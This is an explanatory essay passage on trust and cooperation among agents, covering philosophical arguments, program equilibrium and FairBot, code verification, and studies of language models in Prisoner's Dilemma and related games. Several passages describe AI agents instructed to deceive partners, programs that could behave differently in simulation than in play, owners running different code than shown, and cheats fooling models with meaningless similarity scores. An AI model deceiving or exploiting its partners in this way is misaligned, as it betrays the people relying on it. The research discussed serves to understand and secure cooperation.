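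*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes tying every agent to a verified person or organization, so that a hundred endorsements from one owner's agents would not count as independent. Owners who wanted to protect their reputations would also have a reason not to let an agent cheat and start over. But partners would still need to know whether the agent was running the same code as when it earned its good record. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that there is still no systematic way to link an agent's code to the user responsible for it and to a means of holding that user accountable.

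## Must an agent value trustworthiness for its own sake?

Repeated dealings and reputation give an agent a reason to cooperate only while a betrayal would harm it later. Some philosophers and game theorists think such incentives are enough, and that a trustworthy agent is simply one whose interest lies in cooperating. Others think that an agent that would betray a partner whenever it stood to gain isn't trustworthy, even if that situation never arises, and that partners who can recognize such an agent will avoid it.

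### The case for incentives

Russell Hardin thought people could be trustworthy because they wanted a relationship to continue. For example, a plumber who hopes you will hire them again cares whether your pipes leak. Hardin called this *encapsulated interest*. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes his definition from *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), in which you "encapsulate my interests in your own interests."

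Binmore defends a similar view, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes, that rational people can cooperate without being nice. He accepts that most people often make small sacrifices for others and that a few sometimes make big ones, but he sees no good support for claims that people are more altruistic than this. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, gives the example of vampire bats, which die if they find no blood for several nights in a row. A hungry bat begs from a roostmate, which is much more likely to help if the beggar has helped it before. Human hunter-gatherers share meat very equally. According to Binmore, they do so mostly because their neighbors punish anyone who doesn't, and they secretly hoard food when they think they can get away with it.

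The hoarding shows that incentives fail when agents can avoid being watched. Binmore's foragers follow the norm under constant, envious monitoring that he thinks we would find unbearable. An agent with the same motives but more privacy would cheat more.

Another objection, based on motives, is that Hardin's definition captures only reliability, not trustworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. He is trustworthy by Hardin's definition, because he values the relationship and serves most of their interests, but the women would disagree if they knew his motive.

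A buyer who only wants the goods delivered may not care about the seller's motives for their own sake, but motives help to predict conduct. The employer's good treatment would probably end when his daydreams did, and the plumber may do worse work in the week before he retires.

The motive for being trustworthy doesn't have to be affection. We trust strangers without supposing that they feel any goodwill toward us, and their commitment to common decency would be enough to justify that trust.

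### Kuipers's argument

In *Trust and Cooperation*, Kuipers argues that trustworthiness should be among the things an agent values. His argument has four premises:

1. Agents that care only about their own material reward defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and both do badly.
2. Repeating the game can make cooperation pay, but the result is fragile.
3. If the choice that maximizes utility is obviously worse than an available alternative, the model of the decision is probably wrong.
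4. The missing factor is trustworthiness.

He concludes that the utility function, the measure an agent tries to maximize, should include trustworthiness explicitly.

On the second premise, Kuipers points out that finitely and infinitely repeated games give different results, and that the calculations usually assume the same game is played every time. The results do depend on these assumptions, though a little doubt about a partner's motives can sustain cooperation through most of a long finite game.

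The third premise is weaker. Kuipers compares the dilemma to a model that ignores air resistance, which works for a jump from his garage roof but can't show why someone leaving an airplane needs a parachute. But that model makes a false prediction, while the standard model of the dilemma predicts a bad outcome of a kind that does happen. Hume's two farmers lose their harvests, and fishing fleets deplete fish stocks. The premise makes better sense as advice that a designer who can choose what an agent maximizes should choose something else if the first choice leads to disaster.

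### Putting trustworthiness into the payoffs

Kuipers works with the prison story and sets the sentences at four years for keeping silent alone, three each if both testify and one each if neither does. He then adds 1 to a player's utility for cooperating and subtracts 1 for defecting. The table shows your utility before and after the change, with each year in jail counting as −1:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
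|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | −1 becomes 0 | −4 becomes −3 |
| **You defect** | 0 becomes −1 | −3 becomes −4 |

Cooperating now gives you 1 more unit of utility than defecting, whatever your partner does. It is therefore the dominant strategy, and two players who maximize this new utility both keep silent.

The same adjustment fails in the game with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 3 + 1 and defecting yields 5 − 1, so both yield 4. If the bonus and the penalty are both x, cooperating with a cooperator is better only if 3 + x > 5 − x, so x must exceed 1. Cooperating with a defector is better if x > 1 − x, which requires only that x exceed 0.5.

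| Bonus and penalty (x) | Against a cooperator: cooperate or defect | Against a defector: cooperate or defect | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 or 5 | 0 or 1 | Always defect |
| 0.75 | 3.75 or 4.25 | 0.75 or 0.25 | Do the opposite of your partner |
| 1 | 4 or 4 | 1 or 0 | Cooperate with a defector; either choice with a cooperator |
| 1.5 | 4.5 or 3.5 | 1.5 or −0.5 | Always cooperate |

An x of 0.75 produces a perverse agent that exploits cooperators and cooperates with defectors. A designer who adds some concern for trustworthiness, but too little, could produce a similar agent. Kuipers admits that his remedy isn't robust to the choice of reward and penalty.

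The bonus and penalty must be larger when the stakes are higher. Ashley gained about $17.45 by outbidding the other seven students in Hamermesh's auction, so a bonus and penalty would have had to be worth more than $8.72 each to stop her. An agent with a fixed bonus will therefore break faith if the gain is large enough, as will an agent that keeps faith for the sake of future business. But the bonus, unlike the prospect of future business, still gives the agent a reason to keep faith in the last round and when nobody is watching.

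### Has the dilemma gone away?

Binmore would say that Kuipers has solved a different game and that cooperation is no more achievable in the original. To Binmore, the original players' failure to cooperate is no more paradoxical than a strong swimmer drowning with his feet set in concrete.

Kuipers expects this objection and replies that he means to change the game, because the first model was wrong. Years in jail are easy to count, but the prisoners' preferences do not necessarily follow them.

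Binmore and Kuipers disagree less than they seem to. In *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, Lehtinen (2011) explains that Binmore separates modeling a game, which includes writing down the payoffs, from analyzing it, which means working out how the players will act. Binmore wants concerns such as sympathy and commitment to go into the payoffs at the modeling stage, and objects only when someone brings them in later to escape the conclusion. Kuipers can accept that rule because he changes the model. Both would expect defection with the first set of payoffs and cooperation with the second, but they still disagree about which set describes real agents.

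It can be hard to tell whether an agent values trustworthiness for its own sake. Binmore holds that a payoff merely records what a player would choose, so someone who cooperates shows that the game wasn't a Prisoner's Dilemma. Lehtinen agrees that anyone really in the dilemma should defect, but denies that moves in a game can define its payoffs, because the players never get to choose among all four outcomes and we see only the moves they make. For the same reason, we can't tell from one cooperative move whether an agent values trustworthiness itself or just expects to meet the other player again.

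Kuipers also answers critics who would allow only "objective" payoffs such as money or jail time. He says that a poker player who ignores an opponent's willingness to bluff plays badly. That's true, but the good player still wants only to win chips, and considers the opponent's character because it affects the odds. In the same way, your partner's trustworthiness affects what you should expect, but it doesn't give you a reason to be trustworthy yourself.

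### The driver in the desert

Being trustworthy can benefit an agent if others can see that it is trustworthy. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a well-known example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A driver's car breaks down at night in a desert, and the only other person there is a stranger with a car. The driver has no money on him but promises the stranger a large reward once they reach his home. He never does what will be worse for him, so he won't pay once he is safe. He also cannot lie convincingly, so the stranger sees that the promise is false and drives away.

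A driver who would keep his promise gets home. He has to pay the reward, but he is much better off than if he had spent the night in the desert. So a driver who always does what is best for himself does worse than one who would keep his promise.

He can't solve this by deciding in the desert that he will pay. Once he is safely home, he gains nothing by paying, and the stranger can foresee this. He must already be someone who would pay, perhaps because breaking a promise would trouble him more than losing the money.

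Philosophers disagree about whether paying would then be rational. Parfit thought that it could be rational to make yourself disposed to act irrationally, but that the later act would still be irrational. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. The stranger needs to know only whether the driver will pay, not whether paying would be rational.

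### How visible must a disposition be?

Gauthier applied the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma. A *straightforward maximizer* defects whenever defecting gives it the highest payoff. A *constrained maximizer* cooperates with partners it expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. If all agents could perfectly detect each other's dispositions, constrained maximizers would get a payoff of 3 with one another, and straightforward maximizers would never get more than 1.

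Nobody is that easy to read, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the claim that people are at least "translucent", because we can often predict what others will do. Firms and countries that have to deliberate in public may be easier to read than individuals.

Three quantities determine how much visibility is enough. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one into cooperating and then defects. In every other meeting, both players defect and each get a payoff of 1.

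With the standard payoffs, recognition raises a constrained maximizer's payoff from 1 to 3, and being fooled lowers it from 1 to 0. On average it gets

1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q.

A straightforward maximizer gets 5 instead of 1 when it fools someone, for an average of

1 + 4rq.

Constrained maximizers therefore do better if

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

So they must recognize one another more than twice as often as others fool them, and by a wider margin if they are rare:

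| Share of constrained maximizers | p/q must exceed | Highest tolerable q if they always recognize each other |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.06 | 49% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 40% |
| 10% | 6.5 | 15% |

This makes it hard for constrained maximizers to establish themselves in a population of defectors, where they rarely meet anyone worth cooperating with and almost everyone is trying to fool them.

Parfit's driver needs much less. Suppose a stranger believes honest drivers 90 percent of the time and dishonest ones 60 percent of the time. If the rescue is worth $10,000 to the driver and the reward is $1,000, an honest driver gains $8,100 on average and a dishonest one $6,000. At these rates, honest drivers do better as long as the reward is less than a third of what the rescue is worth. The driver saves little by withholding the reward compared with what he gains by being believed, whereas in the Prisoner's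 Dilemma a successful deceiver gains 4 over mutual defection and a successful cooperator only 2.

Visibility doesn't give an agent a reason to be fair to everyone. The philosopher Peter Danielson designed a strategy called *reciprocal cooperation*, which cooperates only with partners that would cooperate if it did and would defect if it didn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it does as well as constrained maximization against several kinds of partner and better against an unconditional cooperator, which it exploits for a payoff of 5 where a constrained maximizer gets 3. Unlike an agent that keeps faith only because it benefits from doing so, an agent that values trustworthiness for its own sake has a reason not to exploit such a partner.

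### Why not just look trustworthy?

An agent that could fake the signs of trustworthiness would be trusted without having to keep its promises. For example, it would be rescued from the desert and keep its money.

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions such as guilt make people keep promises they would gain by breaking. The same emotions show in the face and the voice, which are hard to control. A blush is useful to an honest person because a dishonest one can't easily suppress it or produce it on demand. If everyone could fake such signs perfectly, nobody would have reason to take notice of them.

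Frank, Gilovich and Regan tested whether people can read one another in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). They used the same set-up as in their work on economics students, with about half an hour of talk and promises allowed, and asked each student to predict what the other two would do. There were 198 predictions:

| Prediction | Partner cooperated | Partner defected |
|---|---|---|
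| Will cooperate | 130 | 31 |
| Will defect | 16 | 21 |

The students had some ability to predict their partners' choices. Of the partners they expected to cooperate, 81 percent did, and of those they expected to defect, 57 percent did, more than twice the overall defection rate of 26 percent.

But the table also shows that deception often succeeded, since the students expected cooperation from 60 percent of those who defected, compared with 89 percent of those who cooperated. If two cooperators judge each other independently, they recognize each other 79 percent of the time, so p/q is about 1.3. With 74 percent of players cooperating and the standard payoffs, Gauthier's condition requires a ratio of about 2.2. So defectors would have earned more than cooperators, even against partners who refused to cooperate with anyone they suspected. If the reward were modest, the same ability to read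 people would be good enough for Parfit's driver.

The students may not have been judging character, either. A friendly conversation could have made all three members of a group more cooperative, and they might have noticed that mood instead of one another's dispositions. Orbell and Dawes ran experiments in which people could choose not to play, and found evidence that those who expected cooperation based that expectation on their own tendency to cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those players weren't directly perceiving their partners' character.

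Binmore has called arguments like Gauthier's and Frank's the "transparent disposition fallacy". He doubts that people can commit themselves in advance to acting against their later interests, or that others can reliably tell when they have. Frank's data support Binmore's second doubt for strangers who have talked for half an hour. They are less informative about people who have known each other for years and have seen each other's behavior when cheating would be easy.

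Even a long record of good conduct doesn't prove that an agent is trustworthy, since a calculating player like Bill in Kreps and colleagues' model could have the same record. But to keep up the pretense, Bill has to do nearly everything a trustworthy player would, so his partner gets most of the benefit and is hurt only when Bill stops pretending.

On Frank's account, honest and dishonest people can coexist indefinitely, because checking a partner takes effort. Where nearly everyone is honest, people stop checking. Defectors then do well until they are common enough to make checking worthwhile again.

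### Building the disposition into a machine

Parfit's driver can't make himself honest by wishing to be, but the maker of an artificial agent may be able to choose its aims. Kuipers argues that makers should design robots to be trustworthy and to show that they are. He adds that what one robot learns about right conduct might be copied to a similar enough robot, whereas each person has to learn it anew.

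He also points out that robots don't care about losing opportunities when society refuses to trust them. Their designers, manufacturers and owners do, so Hardin's kind of incentive works on them. It gives a company with a brand to protect a reason to build an honest shopping agent, but a fraudster who plans to disappear still has reason to build one that only looks honest.

Whoever can give an agent an aim can also take it away. Suppose the driver in the desert has a software agent negotiate the rescue, and the agent is built to keep its promises. Once he is home, the driver can change its instructions or cut off its access to his bank account. The stranger then gets nothing, even though the agent meant to pay when it made the promise. To rely on the promise, the stranger would need to know what the agent aims at and whether the driver can change that aim or block the payment before it is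 due.

The stranger also can't rely on involuntary signs, such as blushing, to judge whether a program is honest. A program can produce a sincere-sounding message whether or not it will pay, so partners need other evidence, which they could get by inspecting its code, for example.

To use Kuipers's rewards of +1 and −1, a designer must also first label one action "cooperate" and the other "defect". In a real negotiation, that would mean deciding whether withholding a reserve price or delivering late counts as betrayal. Kuipers doubts that any short formula can capture such judgments, and he considers it an open problem to find a utility measure that accounts for trust and is still fast enough for a robot to use. He proposes combining quick reactions to familiar patterns with slower deliberation and learning from past cases.

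An agent that has learned from thousands of examples might judge difficult cases better than one with a simple rule, but a partner would find it harder to check. Rules have exceptions and unintended consequences, as Kuipers notes, but they are simple and easy to explain. A stranger could more easily verify that an agent always pays the agreed price on arrival than that it has good judgment.

Owners can also reduce how much partners need to know about an agent's aims. If the driver's agent could place the reward with a third party before the journey, to be released when the driver got home, the stranger would need to trust only the third party. This commitment would work even for an agent that cared only about money, but it requires the parties to foresee what could go wrong, and it ties up the money during the journey. An agent that values being trustworthy is most useful for the parts of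 a deal that the parties did not think to write down.

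## Can programs show each other that they will cooperate?

The stranger in the desert has to judge the driver's honesty from his face and voice. A program can instead give its partner the full text of the procedure it will use to choose its move. The partner can then work out that move in advance, even if the two have no history and will never meet again.

### A program that recognizes its copy

Suppose two players each write a program to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma for them. Each program receives the other's text as input and then chooses a move. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

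His example program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3 in the standard game. A player who submits anything else faces a partner that defects, and so gets at most 1. This works even if both players care only about their own payoffs.

Defecting is still the better reply to any fixed move. But a player can't switch to defecting without changing its program's text, which its partner reads and bases its move on. The program is therefore a commitment, like the swapped slips in Murphy's class.

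The rule fails if the two programs are worded differently. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who works on cooperation between AI systems, gives an example in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP. One player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". The two rules mean the same thing, but the texts don't match, so both programs defect. An extra space would have the same effect. Players can avoid this by agreeing on a text beforehand, which strangers who write their programs separately can't do.

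### Looking for a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proposed a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proof is about what the other program does, so the spacing and wording of its code don't matter.

FairBot finds no proof that an unconditional defector will cooperate, because a sound proof system proves only true statements. It therefore defects and gets 1 instead of 0. It easily finds a proof that an unconditional cooperator will cooperate, so it cooperates and gets 3, although it would have got 5 by defecting.

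The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems possible either that both find a proof and cooperate or that neither does and both defect.

A result in mathematical logic called *Löb's theorem* rules out the second outcome. Let P be any statement. The theorem says that if a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. This is surprising because such systems can't prove in general that whatever they prove is true. Now let P be "both FairBots cooperate":

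1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. Each FairBot would then find a proof that its partner cooperates, and would cooperate itself.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The proof system can establish this just from the text of the programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, P does have a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

A real program can't search for proofs forever. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length. Two FairBots cooperate if their limits are long enough, even if the limits differ, but if the limits are too short, they find no proof and defect. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since verified this kind of cooperation in Lean, a language in which a computer checks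 every step of a proof.

The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. A more optimistic program cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, by the same argument with P as "both programs defect".

Duclaux and colleagues also showed that when this optimist plays FairBot, FairBot defects and gets 5, while the optimist cooperates and gets 0. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the same swap would turn any proof that the optimist cooperates into a proof that FairBot defects. But FairBot would find the first proof and cooperate, which would make the second proof's conclusion false. Neither proof can therefore exist, so FairBot defects by default and the optimist cooperates by default.

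FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, although it could get 5 by defecting, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator would. On AXRP, Oesterheld gives a reason to cooperate with them. Your opponent might choose at random between an unconditional cooperator and a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with unconditional cooperators. If you defect against unconditional cooperators, you get 5 against the first program but at most 1 against the second, because it defects against you. If you cooperate with both, you get 3 either way, which is better on average if the second program is the more likely one.

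### Simulating the partner

A program could also simulate its partner's program and copy its move. But if both programs do this, each keeps simulating the other and neither ever produces a move. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) avoids this endless loop with a program that has a small probability ε of cooperating without simulating its partner. Otherwise, it simulates how its partner would act against it and copies that move.

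Suppose ε is 0.05 and two of these programs meet. At each step, the running program has a 5 percent chance of cooperating without starting another simulation. The chance of getting through 100 steps without stopping is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, and the average chain contains 0.95/0.05 = 19 simulations. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both players cooperate and earn 3 each.

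An unconditional defector gets 5 if the program cooperates outright and 1 if the program simulates it first. On average that is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.20, far less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating. A smaller ε gives better protection but takes longer to run:

| ε | Average number of simulations between two copies | Defector's payoff | Program's payoff against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
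| 0.01 | 99 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 1.80 | 0.80 |

Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat, with the simulation replacing the previous round. It also resembles generous tit-for-tat, because it leaves a share ε of defections unpunished. As with that strategy, a partner doesn't gain by defecting more often as long as ε is below a third. The partner must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real game, or it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

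Strangers' programs can cooperate even if they use different methods. Suppose one player's program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my partner will too". It can easily prove this about Oesterheld's program, which either cooperates outright or copies its partner's move, so both programs cooperate.

Simulation is harder in larger groups because, with three players, each program has to simulate two others. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is 0.05, that is 1.9, so the number of simulations grows exponentially. In *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) give a version that is sure to stop even with more than two players.

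### Language models as readers

Programmers had little success applying these ideas to arbitrary code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that programs in an open tournament in 2013 received each other's source code, but the top three finishers ignored it and played at random. Language models may do better because they can read code without proving anything about it.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave 12 models the code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the code had no comments or revealing class names, and 84 percent of the time when the researchers had scrambled every name. Models made more mistakes with programs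 that used randomness.

If an agent could judge both cooperators and defectors with 88 percent accuracy, two conditional cooperators would recognize each other 77 percent of the time, and a defector would fool a conditional cooperator 12 percent of the time. The ratio of these rates is about 6.5, compared with 1.3 for Frank's students. Gauthier's condition requires a ratio of only 2.5 when half the population are conditional cooperators. But the 239 programs came from a public library, and nobody had written them to fool a reader.

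Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2 agents write programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds, after which the agents saw each other's code and rewrote their own. Some agents were told to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents.

It is unclear how much the readable code contributed. The agents' programs used the partner's code most in the first version and much less in later ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which doesn't require reading any code. In a simulation where successful types spread, populations of honest agents and of deceptive agents were both stable. In a second game, where agents collected coins on a grid, those told only to maximize their payoff took over.

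In Glass's own tournament, players write their strategies in plain English instead of code. One player decides whether to split 60 units equally or take everything, and can base the decision on the other's written strategy. A language model reads both strategies and applies the deciding player's. Each pair plays two rounds, swapping roles, and Glass assumes that extra units are worth less the more a player has. Under this assumption, the two rounds together form a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 7.55, R = 6.87, P = 4.11 and S = 3.43.

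The winner among nine strategies shared only with those that would share with it, scoring 59.1 in total. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking came last with 40.4. Two other models agreed with at least 96 percent of the original decisions. However, the ranking depends on which nine strategies took part, and nobody could write one strategy and follow another. The outcome also depended on the model acting as judge. When two players would each share only if the other would, both sharing and both taking are consistent with their strategies, and the model happened to choose sharing.

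### Is the code shown the code that runs?

In Tennenholtz's model, a shared computer runs both programs, so players can be sure that the text they read is the program that chooses the move. Without a shared computer, an owner could show one program and run another. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that an owner could also change the program after the other player has read it.

Some computer chips have a protected area designed to keep a running program safe from tampering. In *remote attestation*, the chip signs a statement containing a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the code in that area. A partner who has read the code can calculate its hash and check that it matches the signed one.

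This doesn't help much if the owner wants to keep the code secret. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, the partner then knows that a particular program is running but not whether it is trustworthy. An auditor could inspect the code in private and publish a verdict along with its hash, but the partner would then have to trust the auditor.

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), a company publishes a hash of its model and, with every answer, sends a proof that this model produced it. It doesn't have to reveal the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training. Early systems could handle only image classifiers with millions of weights. *Toward Web 4.0* describes zkLLM as the first to handle a language model with 13 billion weights. The time and memory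 these proofs need still depend heavily on the model's design and the length of the text, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

Both methods can establish which program produced an answer, but neither stops the driver in the desert from emptying the bank account his honest agent meant to pay from.

### When the program is a neural network

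Reading a language model's weights doesn't tell a partner much about what the model will do. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that a network can have billions of weights, and that very different weights can produce the same behavior. If one network took another's weights as input, it would have to be larger to process them, and the second network would then have to grow to process the first one's weights.

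Simulation avoids this problem, since you can run a network without understanding it. But the other agent has to give you a working copy or let you test one, and each simulation of a large model costs money.

A model can also write a short program that makes the decision. Lin and colleagues had o4-mini write programs in response to a partner's code, and the pairs quickly reached the best outcome in three simple games. In a more complex task, where two agents had to collect food together, the results were unstable. The players' interests coincided in all of these games, so the experiments show that models can coordinate by reading code, but not that they can rule out betrayal.

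Partners may also be able to cooperate without seeing each other's full program. Duclaux and colleagues modeled programs that receive only partial information about each other. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more information allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation when successful programs spread.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues gave language models only a score for how similar their partner was. Suppose you and a similar partner both plan to cooperate, and you consider defecting. If your partner would make the same switch with probability b, your expected payoff from defecting is b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5 = 5 − 4b. This is less than the 3 you would get from mutual cooperation if b is above one half. The reasoning is controversial because your choice is evidence of what your partner will do but doesn't cause it.

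Six of the nine models roughly followed this reasoning, always defecting when the score was 0 percent and always cooperating once it reached somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent, but never at 100 percent.

The models were poor at judging whether a score meant anything. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly treated it as noise, and they still cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 percent. A cheat could therefore get some models to cooperate by showing them a meaningless score.

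### Who gains most, and who reveals most?

Even when programs can read each other perfectly, there is more than one way to share the gains from cooperation. Tennenholtz proved a version of the folk theorem for programs that play only once, which means that many divisions are possible. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. In another equilibrium, one program cooperates with certainty and the other with 60 percent probability, and each defects if the other player submits a different program. In the standard game, the first player then gets 1.8 on average and the second gets 3.8.

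A player who publishes such a program first may be able to force its terms on a partner that reads it. If both players publish such demands, each gets a payoff of 1. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that being able to commit credibly also enables extortion and brinkmanship.

An agent that reveals more than its partner runs a different risk. If its code shows that it always cooperates, a partner with hidden code can safely defect. FairBot is safer because it defects unless it can prove that its partner will cooperate. But it can't prove this about hidden code, so the two gain nothing from FairBot's openness. In a negotiation, the code may also contain information that the other side can use. Suppose a buyer's program will pay up to $900 for something the seller would sell for $500. A seller who reads the program can demand $900 and keep the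 whole $400 gain from the trade.

DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore study programs that use the partner's program to decide what private information to reveal. For example, the buyer's program could reveal its limit only to a seller whose program would split the difference. The seller would first have to make enough of its code readable for the buyer to check this.

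## Do today's AI agents cooperate, and what makes them do so?

Language models can play these games by reading the rules and their partner's past moves as text and replying with a move. Studies of older models mostly found them cooperative. In *Nicer than humans* (2025), Fontana and colleagues had Llama-2, Llama-3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against opponents that defected at random, some often and some rarely. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), all three cooperated at least as much as a typical person does. Akata and colleagues (2025) found GPT-4 much harsher. Like a grim-trigger player, it never cooperated again once its partner had defected, even if the partner returned to cooperating.

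In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments against strategies such as tit-for-tat. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* reports that OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when punished, while Google's Gemini was quick to take advantage of others. All the models cooperated much more when only AI agents took part.

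Other results from 2025 were less encouraging. Li and Shirado, and separately Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, found that *reasoning models*, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, cooperated less than models that answer directly. The reasoning models often left others to provide shared benefits.

### Six models and four games

Tewolde and colleagues designed CoopEval to compare ways of getting such models to cooperate. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The instructions told each model to maximize its own total points. Every possible combination of models played these games:

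| Game | What each player decides | If all cooperate | If all defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate or defect | 2 each | 1 each |
| Public Goods (three players) | Whether to put a point into a pot that grows by half and is shared equally | 1.5 each | 1 each |
| Traveler's Dilemma | Which price to name, from $2 to $5; both get the lower price, and whoever named it takes $2 from the other | $5 each | $2 each |
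| Trust Game | One player, whether to invest; the other, whether to share the returns | 10 each | 4 each |

When the models played once, with nothing to support cooperation, the recent ones nearly always defected, including the two that are not reasoning models (Qwen and one version of Gemini). Only GPT-4o, from May 2024, cooperated about half the time, though it contributed only about a fifth of the time in the Public Goods game. The average payoff was 7 percent, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 100 percent is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

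Defecting is the right choice for a player with those instructions in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so the result is as much evidence of how well the models understand the game as of how selfish they are.

### Four ways to change the game

Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four arrangements to each game. The first was *repetition* with the same partner. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8, so it lasted five rounds on average, and players could see what happened in the last three. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, T is 3, R is 2 and P is 1, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation with a continuation probability of only 0.5.

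Under *reputation*, players met a new, randomly chosen partner each round and saw that partner's recent record. One version showed only the partner's own past games. The other also showed how the partner's earlier partners had played in their games, how those players' earlier partners had played in theirs, and so on.

A *mediator* is a third party that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If your partner delegates, you get 2 by delegating and at most 1 by choosing your own move. If your partner doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for you, which is your best move anyway, so delegating is weakly dominant. The plan resembles Tennenholtz's program that cooperates only with a copy of itself, except that players have to trust the mediator to follow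 the plan.

A *contract* requires players to pay one another depending on what they do. For example, anyone who defects against a cooperator might owe the cooperator 1.5 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 points, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector also earns 1.5, more than the 1 from mutual defection. Cooperation is therefore dominant, as it would be with any payment above 1 point, provided that someone enforces the contract.

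The models had to devise the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, all of them voted, and the group played under the winning proposal. Most groups needed only one good proposal. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70 to 90 percent of the time.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four arrangements can support full cooperation between self-interested players, if reputation includes the longer records and the game is likely enough to continue. In practice, the results were very different:

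| Arrangement | Share of the cooperative gain | Share after better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, longer records | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 99.9% |

Each combination of models played each game only three times, so small differences mean little, but the gap between reputation and contracts is large. Contracts probably did better than mediators because they left the models less to work out. The best move was usually obvious once a contract was in force, but GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator.

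Contracts divided the gains unevenly, which the average does not show. Because contracts can move points from one player to another, Gemini without reasoning earned 114 percent of what full cooperation would have given it, while Claude earned 56 percent. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts.

### When better-scoring models spread

The last column of the table comes from a simulation of people switching to whichever agents earn more. The simulation starts with equal numbers of each model. Over 1,000 steps, the models that score above average become more common, but no model learns during the simulation.

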